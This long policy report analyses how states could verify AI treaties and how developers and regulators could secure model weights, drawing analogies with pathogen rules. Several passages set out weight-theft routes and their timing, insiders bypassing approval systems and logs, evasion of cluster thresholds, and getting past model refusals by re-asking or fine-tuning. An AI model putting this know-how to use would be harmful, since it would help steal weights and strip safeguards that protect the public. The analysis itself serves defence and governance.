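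In bilateral treaties, the parties used their own inspectors in 95 per cent of cases and institutional inspectors in 4.9 per cent. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two countries can arrange to inspect each other, but that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

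They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty has strong precedent for creating its own institution. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, since more than half of the multilateral cases did not use institutional inspectors. The finding about bilateral treaties is much clearer and implies that a deal between only the United States and China would probably have each country inspect the other. The data show what negotiators chose, but not which inspectors were better at catching violations.

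Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services. They would send inspectors when something looked wrong. They would also protect states' right to watch one another with satellites and other intelligence tools. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such surveillance come from bilateral treaties, so putting one in a multilateral AI treaty would be new.

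The analysis, which came out of a two-day research event, acknowledges several differences between weapons and AI. A nerve agent such as sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have stayed largely the same since 1997, but cluster inspectors would have to keep revising theirs because AI changes so quickly. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

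### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 draft is the fullest proposal for states to inspect each other's AI. It aims to stop the development of superintelligence, probably for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. This section focuses on how countries that distrust each other would check compliance with the draft's limits on training, which are described earlier.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. An Executive Council, at first only those two, would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and could propose new limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China would not accept it as a state party. The draft suggests copying the arrangement under which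 the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is outside the nuclear treaty.

Chip tracking would start at the factories, and production would stop wherever the coalition could not monitor it. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site if necessary, and submit a register of its chips. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could destroy chips only under supervision, which would close the scrapping loophole described earlier.

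The cluster threshold in President Biden's executive order is 6,250 times higher than the 16-chip limit. A cluster just above the 16-chip limit would draw about 24 kW, far too little to find by satellite. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The 120-day deadline therefore looks unrealistic for small clusters, even if governments met it for large ones.

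Groups of up to 16 chips could remain unmonitored. By the draft's estimate, one such group would take two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. But 100 groups working together without loss of efficiency would take about a week, and their chips would cost around $50 million. Linking them would violate the draft, which treats linked groups as a single cluster, but someone would have to notice the link. States would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, and the draft does not require a register of every chip outside monitored clusters.

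At **monitored sites**, private owners could keep their chips, but verification would be continuous. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve any permitted training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing, at the site, before it began. The technical body could examine all the code and data under supervision, but inspectors could not remove storage devices. If nobody could verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Military sites could have less intrusive checks, though other countries might see that as unfair.

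Continuous inspection would require many inspectors. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. If the coalition gathered the world's clusters into 500 sites, and the United States and China each kept two inspectors at every site, they would need 2,000 in total, compared with about 100 inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Automated monitoring could reduce the number, but Scher and colleagues consider two to five years the most relevant estimate of how long it would take to develop chip security that could withstand a capable state.

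The research limits are the most unusual part of the draft. It would ban or control work on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across scattered sites, in addition to the research on algorithms mentioned earlier. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make this conceivable. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could explore a different approach to AI without being noticed. In the United States, a ban on publishing could conflict with free speech law. The closest precedent is a law that automatically makes certain nuclear information secret, and no court has settled whether that is constitutional.

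### Responding to violations

Under the draft, evidence of cheating could come from intelligence services or from whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum. Any member could then request a challenge inspection, a visit to a site where it suspects a violation. But the Executive Council would have to approve the visit by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

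The table compares this with earlier treaties.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who could stop an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody routinely; the Security Council can investigate a complaint | Any permanent member, by veto |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The treaty's own organisation | Three-quarters of its Executive Council, for a challenge inspection |
| INF Treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union | Neither, within agreed limits, but inspectors could visit only listed sites |
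| MIRI's draft | Inspectors from member states, coordinated by a technical body | The United States or China, for a challenge inspection |

The chemical weapons rule is much better for the inspectors, because a visit goes ahead unless a large majority objects. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to make such requests when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically. Adding that to MIRI's draft would remove the veto where it matters most, but the United States and China might refuse to sign because of it.

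If a country kept violating the agreement, the other members could apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually act to disrupt its AI development. Keeping chips in known places would make them easier to disable. Members would also refuse to supply AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. These measures could work against a small state that depends on imports, but using them against the United States or China would risk a confrontation between nuclear powers.

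Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of their plan's drawbacks. Countries would forgo useful advances, the United States would give up its lead, secrets could leak, and an authoritarian government could abuse the powers the plan creates. Because chips would still exist, a country that left the agreement might build a dangerous system quickly. Existing models would also keep running, and the more capable they were when the agreement began, the harder it would be to check that nobody used them for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, so they suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency.

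*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, takes a more modest approach. It discusses three ways to verify commitments that the United States and China share, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which could support one another. It also suggests that the two countries develop verification tools both can trust.

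Shih and colleagues start by turning broad goals into claims that inspectors can check. Inspectors cannot check "we develop AI responsibly," but they might be able to check "this site performed no training run above 10^26 FLOP in March." The United States and China could test a claim like that at one or two volunteered sites without first agreeing to halt AI development. A successful test would provide little evidence about undeclared clusters, but it would show whether inspectors could do their job without obtaining secrets. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing.

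### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first formal talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see American proposals for limits as a trap. But in November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

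China and the United States resumed talks on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit later that week, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention verification of either side's conduct.

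Even an incident channel needs some domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. National registers would help officials investigating an incident identify which clusters might be involved and whom to call, but each government would still decide what to tell the other.

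In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually give inspectors a common standard.

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that he gave no details. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written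 statement from the talks includes that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Neither government has offered to slow AI development. During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent argued that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi called for human control of AI but did not commit to slowing its development, and China opposed the American restrictions on remote access to chips announced that week.

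The next round of the dialogue was due in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. By the end of the month, there appeared to be no public account of the round taking place, apart from the presidents' discussion in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

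## Model weights and pathogens: copying, theft and publication

Pathogens multiply, so the obvious objection to a laboratory regime for AI, that anyone with access can copy a model's weights, applies to laboratories too. If a bacterium divides every 30 minutes and has enough food, one cell becomes about a trillion in 20 hours (2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12). The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) has therefore always dealt with a hazard that can be copied, and in 2009 a committee of scientists concluded that part of its approach was wrong.

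### The argument about counting vials

The National Research Council is part of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In the council's 2009 report *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, the committee objected to rules that make laboratories measure quantities of living organisms. A trace too small to notice can grow into a large amount elsewhere within a day, so the committee thought counting vials produced "a false sense of security".

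The committee recommended controlling access instead. Each laboratory would record which agents it has, where it keeps them, who can reach them and when, and what they are for. These records would cover material in dishes and animals as well as archived stock. Laboratories should still measure what they send to another site, and also toxins, because toxins don't replicate.

FSAP kept counting vials, despite later complaints from GAO's experts. Counting is useful because it requires someone to open the freezer and turns up mislabelled and forgotten vials. But the losses that laboratories reported in 2024 suggest that it mostly catches carelessness.

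The committee's distinction between toxins and organisms also applies inside a data centre. A count can reveal the theft of chips, as it can with toxins, but not the theft of weights, which a thief can copy, as with organisms, without removing anything. An authority could reasonably count the chips in a building and control access to the weights stored there.

### The two hazards side by side

The table compares a dangerous pathogen with the weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private.

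| Property | Pathogen | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Usually found in nature | An expensive training run |
| Copying | Takes hours or days, a growth medium and some skill; the copies can mutate | Takes minutes and one command; every copy is identical |
| Storage | A freezer, or freeze-dried in a vial; some of it dies if conditions are poor | Any large enough disk |
| Movement | Someone has to carry or post it | A network connection, or a disk in a pocket |
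| Detection | Invisible from a distance; a laboratory test can identify a sample | Invisible from a distance; software can recognise an exact copy, unless someone has encrypted it |
| Destruction | Heat or chemicals kill it | The holder deletes the file |
| Recall | A laboratory can ask for vials back, but not for an infection that has spread | A developer can switch off its own servers, but not a copy somebody else has |
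| Use | Skill at growing and spreading it, and sometimes special equipment | Enough chips, and software that is easy to get |
| Spread without help | Some pathogens pass from person to person | The file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips |

Weights are safer than pathogens in the last row, because a laboratory accident can start an outbreak, while a stolen disk does no harm sitting in a drawer. The two differ less on destruction than they appear to in the table, because it is easy to destroy one vial or one file but very hard to prove that no other exists. The smallpox vials found in Maryland in 2014 had been there for about 60 years.

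The National Research Council made a similar comparison between pathogens and nuclear material. Nuclear material doesn't occur in nature in a weapons-ready form, it is difficult and costly to produce, and instruments can often detect it at some distance. None of this is true of most pathogens. Model weights are difficult and costly to produce, like nuclear material, but easy to copy and hide, like pathogens. A government therefore has its best opportunity to intervene before and during the training run, when the project still needs a large building full of chips. This is the strongest argument for regulating clusters, but it also means that much of the benefit disappears once the weights exist.

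Theft that leaves the count unchanged is therefore an old problem. But model weights can be copied more quickly and easily than pathogens, and companies routinely and lawfully release them to everyone, whereas laboratories do not send live anthrax to anyone who asks. The nearest biological equivalent is a published genome, such as that of smallpox virus. Published weights are themselves the hazard, while someone with the genome would still have to build the virus from the sequence, which takes considerable skill. FSAP regulates genetic material that can produce certain viruses, but not the sequence as text.

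### A terabyte in 13 minutes

Take a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second:

10^12 weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10^12 bits

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Copying leaves the original on its disk, so an inspector who counted files or disks would find nothing missing. Each copy can also be copied again. If everyone who has the file passes it to one new person each round at the same speed, there will be 1,024 copies after ten rounds, in a little over two hours.

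Some real models are larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, the model would take about 37 minutes to send. A thief could halve the time by storing each parameter in half a byte, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

But the size of the file also helps defenders. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. Suppose that a service sends its users 100,000 words a second. At six bytes a word, that is 0.6 megabytes per second, so the service would take 19 days to send one terabyte. A terabyte sent out in 13 minutes would therefore stand out from normal traffic.

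A developer could go further and cap the outgoing connection at 10 megabits per second, about twice what this service needs. Copying the weights through that connection would then take at least nine days, which would give the security staff time to react. But the cap would not stop a technician from carrying the weights out on a disk, and it would have to be much higher for a service that produces video. Developers also need faster connections to move weights between their own sites, and one of those would probably be a thief's easiest route.

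FSAP allows seven days for a detailed report of a loss, which would be far too long for model weights. In that time, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send a terabyte of weights 756 times.

### Theft and RAND's security levels

A stolen copy of a model's weights is worth most of what the training run cost. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the weights, a thief also needs chips and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. An expert might work out the architecture from the file itself. RAND estimated in 2024 that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At that price, a thief could generate a 100,000-word book for about 67 cents.

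*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarizes a study that the company's chief executive co-wrote. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. According to the summary, the study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and proposes five security levels, each describing the attacker that a developer should be able to stop.

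| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by capable states |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Even SL5 does not guarantee security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines it as protection that "could plausibly thwart" operations by attackers whose expertise may be years ahead of what is publicly known.

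In 2026, the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3, an outside estimate that the companies' own statements don't confirm or refute. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 of the company policies it compared cover the security of model weights, but these policies describe what companies promise to do. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, has recommended protection ranging from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on a model's capabilities, without claiming that the company has reached either level. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* says that the companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack independent audits.

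Inspectors check a laboratory's building before it can get an FSAP certificate, so the laboratory's own description of its security isn't enough. The same check would be valuable for AI developers even if the required security level were modest. If the SL3 estimate is right, requiring SL5 for a licence straight away would leave nobody able to train a frontier model. A licensing authority would have to set a lower level at first, accept that a determined state could probably steal the weights, and raise the requirement on a published timetable.

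Known leaks have been less sophisticated than the attacks in RAND's upper levels. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. One was Meta's language model in March 2023, and the other was a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases the developer had given the file to selected outsiders and the leak came through a recipient, as it might with a pathogen shipped to another laboratory.

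*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than possession of its weights, because the developer can close the account. But a cluster licence that covered only the developer's own employees would not have applied to the contractor.

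Securing the file also doesn't protect what researchers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the methods that make models better. Some of these methods could be shared in a short conversation or read at a glance from a screen, so neither a cap on traffic nor a register of files would protect them. Biology has the same problem when a scientist remembers how to make a strain more dangerous. RAND thinks developers can still reduce the risk substantially, and that most of them may already be doing what its lower levels require.

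### Insiders

The FBI screening that FSAP requires would suit the people who can read a weights file, but it can miss a dangerous person who has a clean record and a good reason for access. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory.

A two-person rule is one way to guard against a trusted insider. The National Research Council described the strictest form, from the nuclear weapons programme, in which one person works and another only watches. The directors of the main American BSL-4 laboratories objected that the observer would add stress and distraction to dangerous work, and preferred video. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found neither method effective as laboratories were using it. Even a careful observer could miss the theft of a tiny amount of material, and much laboratory work looks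 the same whether or not it is legitimate. The committee preferred to control who enters, using electronic cards and a log of every entry and exit.

A two-person rule should work better for weights than for pathogens. A developer can encrypt the file and use a system that blocks bulk copying until a second person approves, so the rule doesn't depend on that person noticing a theft. Staff who can request or approve copies could still conspire, and the administrators who maintain the approval system could bypass it, so these two groups should get the most thorough screening.

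RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, so a developer can give most employees an interface that returns results without releasing the file. Researchers could run experiments through it, much as a scientist handles a virus through the gloves of a sealed cabinet. Those who study a model's internal workings may need more access, which the developer could approve project by project, as FSAP does for certain experiments.

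The harder constraint on isolating model weights is commercial. A laboratory can lock a pathogen in a freezer for a year, but a company that sells access to a model must keep the weights loaded on machines that millions of people reach through the internet. RAND lists this as one reason developers can't simply isolate their best models.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Far more model weights are lawfully released than stolen. Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish theirs for anyone to download, and these models have stayed fairly close in capability to the best closed ones.

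Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight models and the world's best models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six months if the open-weight model had to score higher than the model it was catching up with.

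Epoch AI thinks these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Developers of closed models also leave some of their most capable models unreleased.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models only on cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested them on longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. On a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI regards the longer attacks as weaker evidence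 because it has fewer of them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a later result for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

| Measure | Models or period | Lag behind closed models |
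|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cyber skills, AISI | Open-weight models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber skills, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

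All the estimates put the gap between open-weight and closed models at three to ten months. It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because it widened on Epoch AI's general measure but narrowed on AISI's cyber measure. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

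This lag limits what securing a closed model's weights can achieve. Even if a developer reaches SL5 and nobody ever steals its model, on these figures anyone could download a model with similar abilities about half a year later, as long as other companies keep publishing theirs. Defenders could use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses during that half year, but they may not finish in time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

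### What a licence can do about a published model

Before publication, a licensing authority can require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities, on the assumption that users will remove its safeguards. AISI's tests suggest that this assumption is right. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again. The authority could also require the developer to give defenders early access to the model, or it could refuse permission to publish.

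Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the authority has little control over them. It can fine the developer, refuse to license its next model, and order websites to remove the file. It can also tell registered cloud companies not to run the model for certain customers. None of these measures removes or disables copies on private machines. Officials could identify the laboratories that had received Dugway's live anthrax, but a developer that publishes weights has no complete list of recipients.

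It also makes no sense to guard the remaining copies of a model once it is published. FSAP regulates anthrax bacteria in laboratories even though they also live in soil, partly because a laboratory's stock is purer and more dangerous. The public copy of a model, by contrast, is identical to the developer's, so RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public.

A licence based on training compute might not reach these developers. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is below the European Union's threshold and about a seventeenth of the 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's executive order. Yet it scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the Capabilities Index. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Most of the companies behind the leading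 open-weight models are Chinese, so an American licence would need a Chinese counterpart.

### The case for open weights

Open weights have substantial benefits, so a government that could stop their publication would still have to decide whether it should. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to the developer. Users can adapt the model to their work, and nobody can change or withdraw it without their consent. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, lists these benefits and adds that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, needs access to weights.

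Open-weight models are also cheaper. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers too, but most users aren't attackers, and a small company pays the same prices to test its own network.

When CDC removed *Brucella abortus* from its list, it set a precedent for weighing such benefits against the danger. For a model, the danger of publication depends on how much it adds to what people can already download. A model no more dangerous than last year's open-weight models adds very little, and a licensing rule that blocked its publication would lose those benefits for almost no gain in safety. There is more reason for caution when a model would be the first open one with a seriously dangerous ability, because nobody can reverse the decision to publish if it turns out to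 be wrong.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so the rule was never tested in practice.

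The exemption for open-weight models meant that a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre in some friendly countries, but not to publish them for the whole world. The drafters exempted these models because a licence can't protect a file that everyone has. Few companies would give away a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid applying for a licence. But the rule therefore dealt only with theft and private transfers, and left out publication, the larger source of the spread of weights.

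Enforcement would also have been difficult, because customs officers can inspect a crate of chips but not a weights file sent abroad as ordinary encrypted traffic. The government would have relied on developers' own records of where they had sent their weights, which is another reason to require such records.

In June 2026, the US government tried controlling access to models instead. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

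The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and the government's evidence was not public, so outsiders could not judge who was right about the danger.

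The order lasted 18 days. It ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the Commerce Department said that the two models no longer needed a licence for export or for "deemed export" (giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States).

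The episode is good evidence that a government can withdraw a closed model very quickly, even without a licensing law. Anthropic still had the weights, so it could switch off the service. The same order would have had no effect on GLM-5.2. The episode also strengthened the case for open weights, because customers who had built their work on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight through no fault of their own.

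Nationality was a poor way to choose whom to cut off. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to verify their users' nationality. Anthropic's statement refers to a model used by hundreds of millions of people, while FSAP screens about 8,900. The law on select agents bars people by nationality only if they are citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. It otherwise relies on individual checks, and it applies to people with access to the organism itself. A similar rule for AI would check the much smaller number of people who can read or move the weights, and leave ordinary users to the developer's safeguards and the customer checks described earlier.

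### A register of access, not of copies

A register of model copies, the counterpart to a register of chips, would be almost impossible to keep accurate. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold a terabyte of weights. If a company served a model of that size from 100,000 H100s in groups of 16, it would have 6,250 copies loaded at once. An inspector would learn nothing from finding one more, because the number would change whenever demand rose or a server failed.

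The laboratory rules that suit weights are mostly the ones the 2009 committee preferred.

| Laboratory rule | Version for weights | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit and log access | Name everyone who can read the full file, and log each time they do | Well |
| Screen staff | Check those people, contractors and system administrators | Well |
| Approve transfers | Approve the receiving sites in advance and log every bulk transfer | Well, until publication |
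| Report theft or loss | Report unauthorised access within hours, even if nothing is missing | Partly; a careful thief may leave no sign |
| Count what is in storage | Count the files | Badly |
| Record destruction | Certify that staff have deleted the file | Badly; other copies may exist |

For each protected model, the register would list the sites that may store it, the person responsible at each site, and the groups of staff with access. The developer would keep the detailed logs and show them to inspectors. An administrator who steals a model might also alter the logs, so a separate team should keep a copy that the administrators can't change.

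The register would have to cover late checkpoints as well as the final model, since they may be nearly as capable. It would also have to cover the compressed versions that developers produce and the versions they adapt for particular customers. Like a genetically modified select agent, an adapted model should stay under the original's rules unless the developer can show that it has lost the dangerous ability and that users couldn't easily restore it.

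Transfers need the most attention. The 2009 committee thought so too, and was willing to measure living organisms only when they moved between sites. Before sending its weights to a cloud company or a government tester, a developer should have to confirm that the recipient's site meets the same security level. This rule would have applied to the outside users through whom Meta's and Mistral's models leaked. If the developer later publishes the weights, the authority should close the entry, because tracking everyone who downloads a public file would burden lawful users without keeping the file from anyone else.

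## Risks a cluster register does not see: small hardware, imitation and network access

A register of large clusters covers the places where developers train frontier models. Once a model is trained, people can run it on far less hardware or train a cheaper model to imitate it. A model running in a registered building can also do damage elsewhere through its network connection.

### Two servers are enough to run a model

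An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 13 of them can hold the one-terabyte model from the previous section:

1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB per chip = 12.5 chips

That leaves very little working memory for the text the model is processing. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a more realistic minimum is two servers, or 16 H100s. They draw about 22 kW and rent for $32 an hour at the price used earlier. The table shows how many copies of the model could run on a site that just meets each threshold.

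| Threshold | H100s | Copies of a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster in President Biden's executive order | 100,000 | 6,250 |
| H.R. 9183, 50 MW | about 35,700 | about 2,200 |
| California's AB 1577, 10 MW | about 7,100 | about 440 |
| US limit on renting chips to Chinese companies | 750 | 46 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | 1 |

Only MIRI's limit is low enough to cover some of the largest models. Kimi K3, for example, would need at least 18 chips even at half a byte per parameter.

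Customer checks at cloud companies would also miss a user with only 16 H100s. The checks Egan and Heim propose would start at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and 16 H100s running at 30 per cent of peak would take 132 years to perform that much computation.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Someone who wants help with a single attack needs only one copy of a model. A fraud that involved conversations with millions of people at once would need many copies, and the cluster running them might be large enough to appear on a register.

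Lowering the threshold to 16 chips would create a register far larger than FSAP's, which has 230 registered entities. About 10 million H100e were operating outside the five best-resourced AI developers at the end of 2025, enough for more than 600,000 groups of 16. Epoch AI thinks the users of this computing power include smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and people working on robotics, biology and recommendation systems.

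Verification researchers have mostly chosen not to go that far. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers only activity that uses thousands of chips for several months, so that inspectors can leave smaller users alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses limiting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. The connections would be fast enough to send users a model's answers but too slow for efficient training across groups. This could help enforce a ban on large training runs, but each group could still run a dangerous model.

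To monitor how people use a model, an authority has to know where every copy is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping the weights inside a well-secured data centre and monitoring it closely. This is sensible for a closed model, but it does not help when anyone can download the weights.

### What it costs to adapt one

Developers can change a finished model by training it a little more on examples of what they want, which is called fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 gives an idea of the cost. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for this stage. The model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use:

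6 × 3.7 × 10^10 parameters × 6.4 × 10^9 tokens ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 0.04 per cent of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that R1 took in total. On the earlier assumptions about speed and price, one pass through the examples would cost $2,600, compared with $7.4 million for all of R1's training. Neither figure includes staff, failed attempts or the work of preparing the examples.

A smaller training job costs almost nothing. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes researchers in Shanghai who further trained a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 10,750 examples. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass would take about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and cost about $43 in computing.

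Memory can be a bigger obstacle than cost. Ordinary training stores several extra numbers for each parameter, bringing the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, so adjusting all of R1's parameters would take 134 H100s. But a developer can instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, which needs little more memory than running the model.

Small-scale fine-tuning can't turn a weak model into a frontier one. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, a sceptical essay from June 2026, argues that the major gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. That takes far more computing than fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Fine-tuning is more dangerous when the model already has a harmful skill and somebody only needs to remove its refusals.

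### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. It is disputed when developers collect answers from a competitor's model without permission, often through fake accounts. These developers never obtain the model's weights, so the security measures in the previous section don't stop them.

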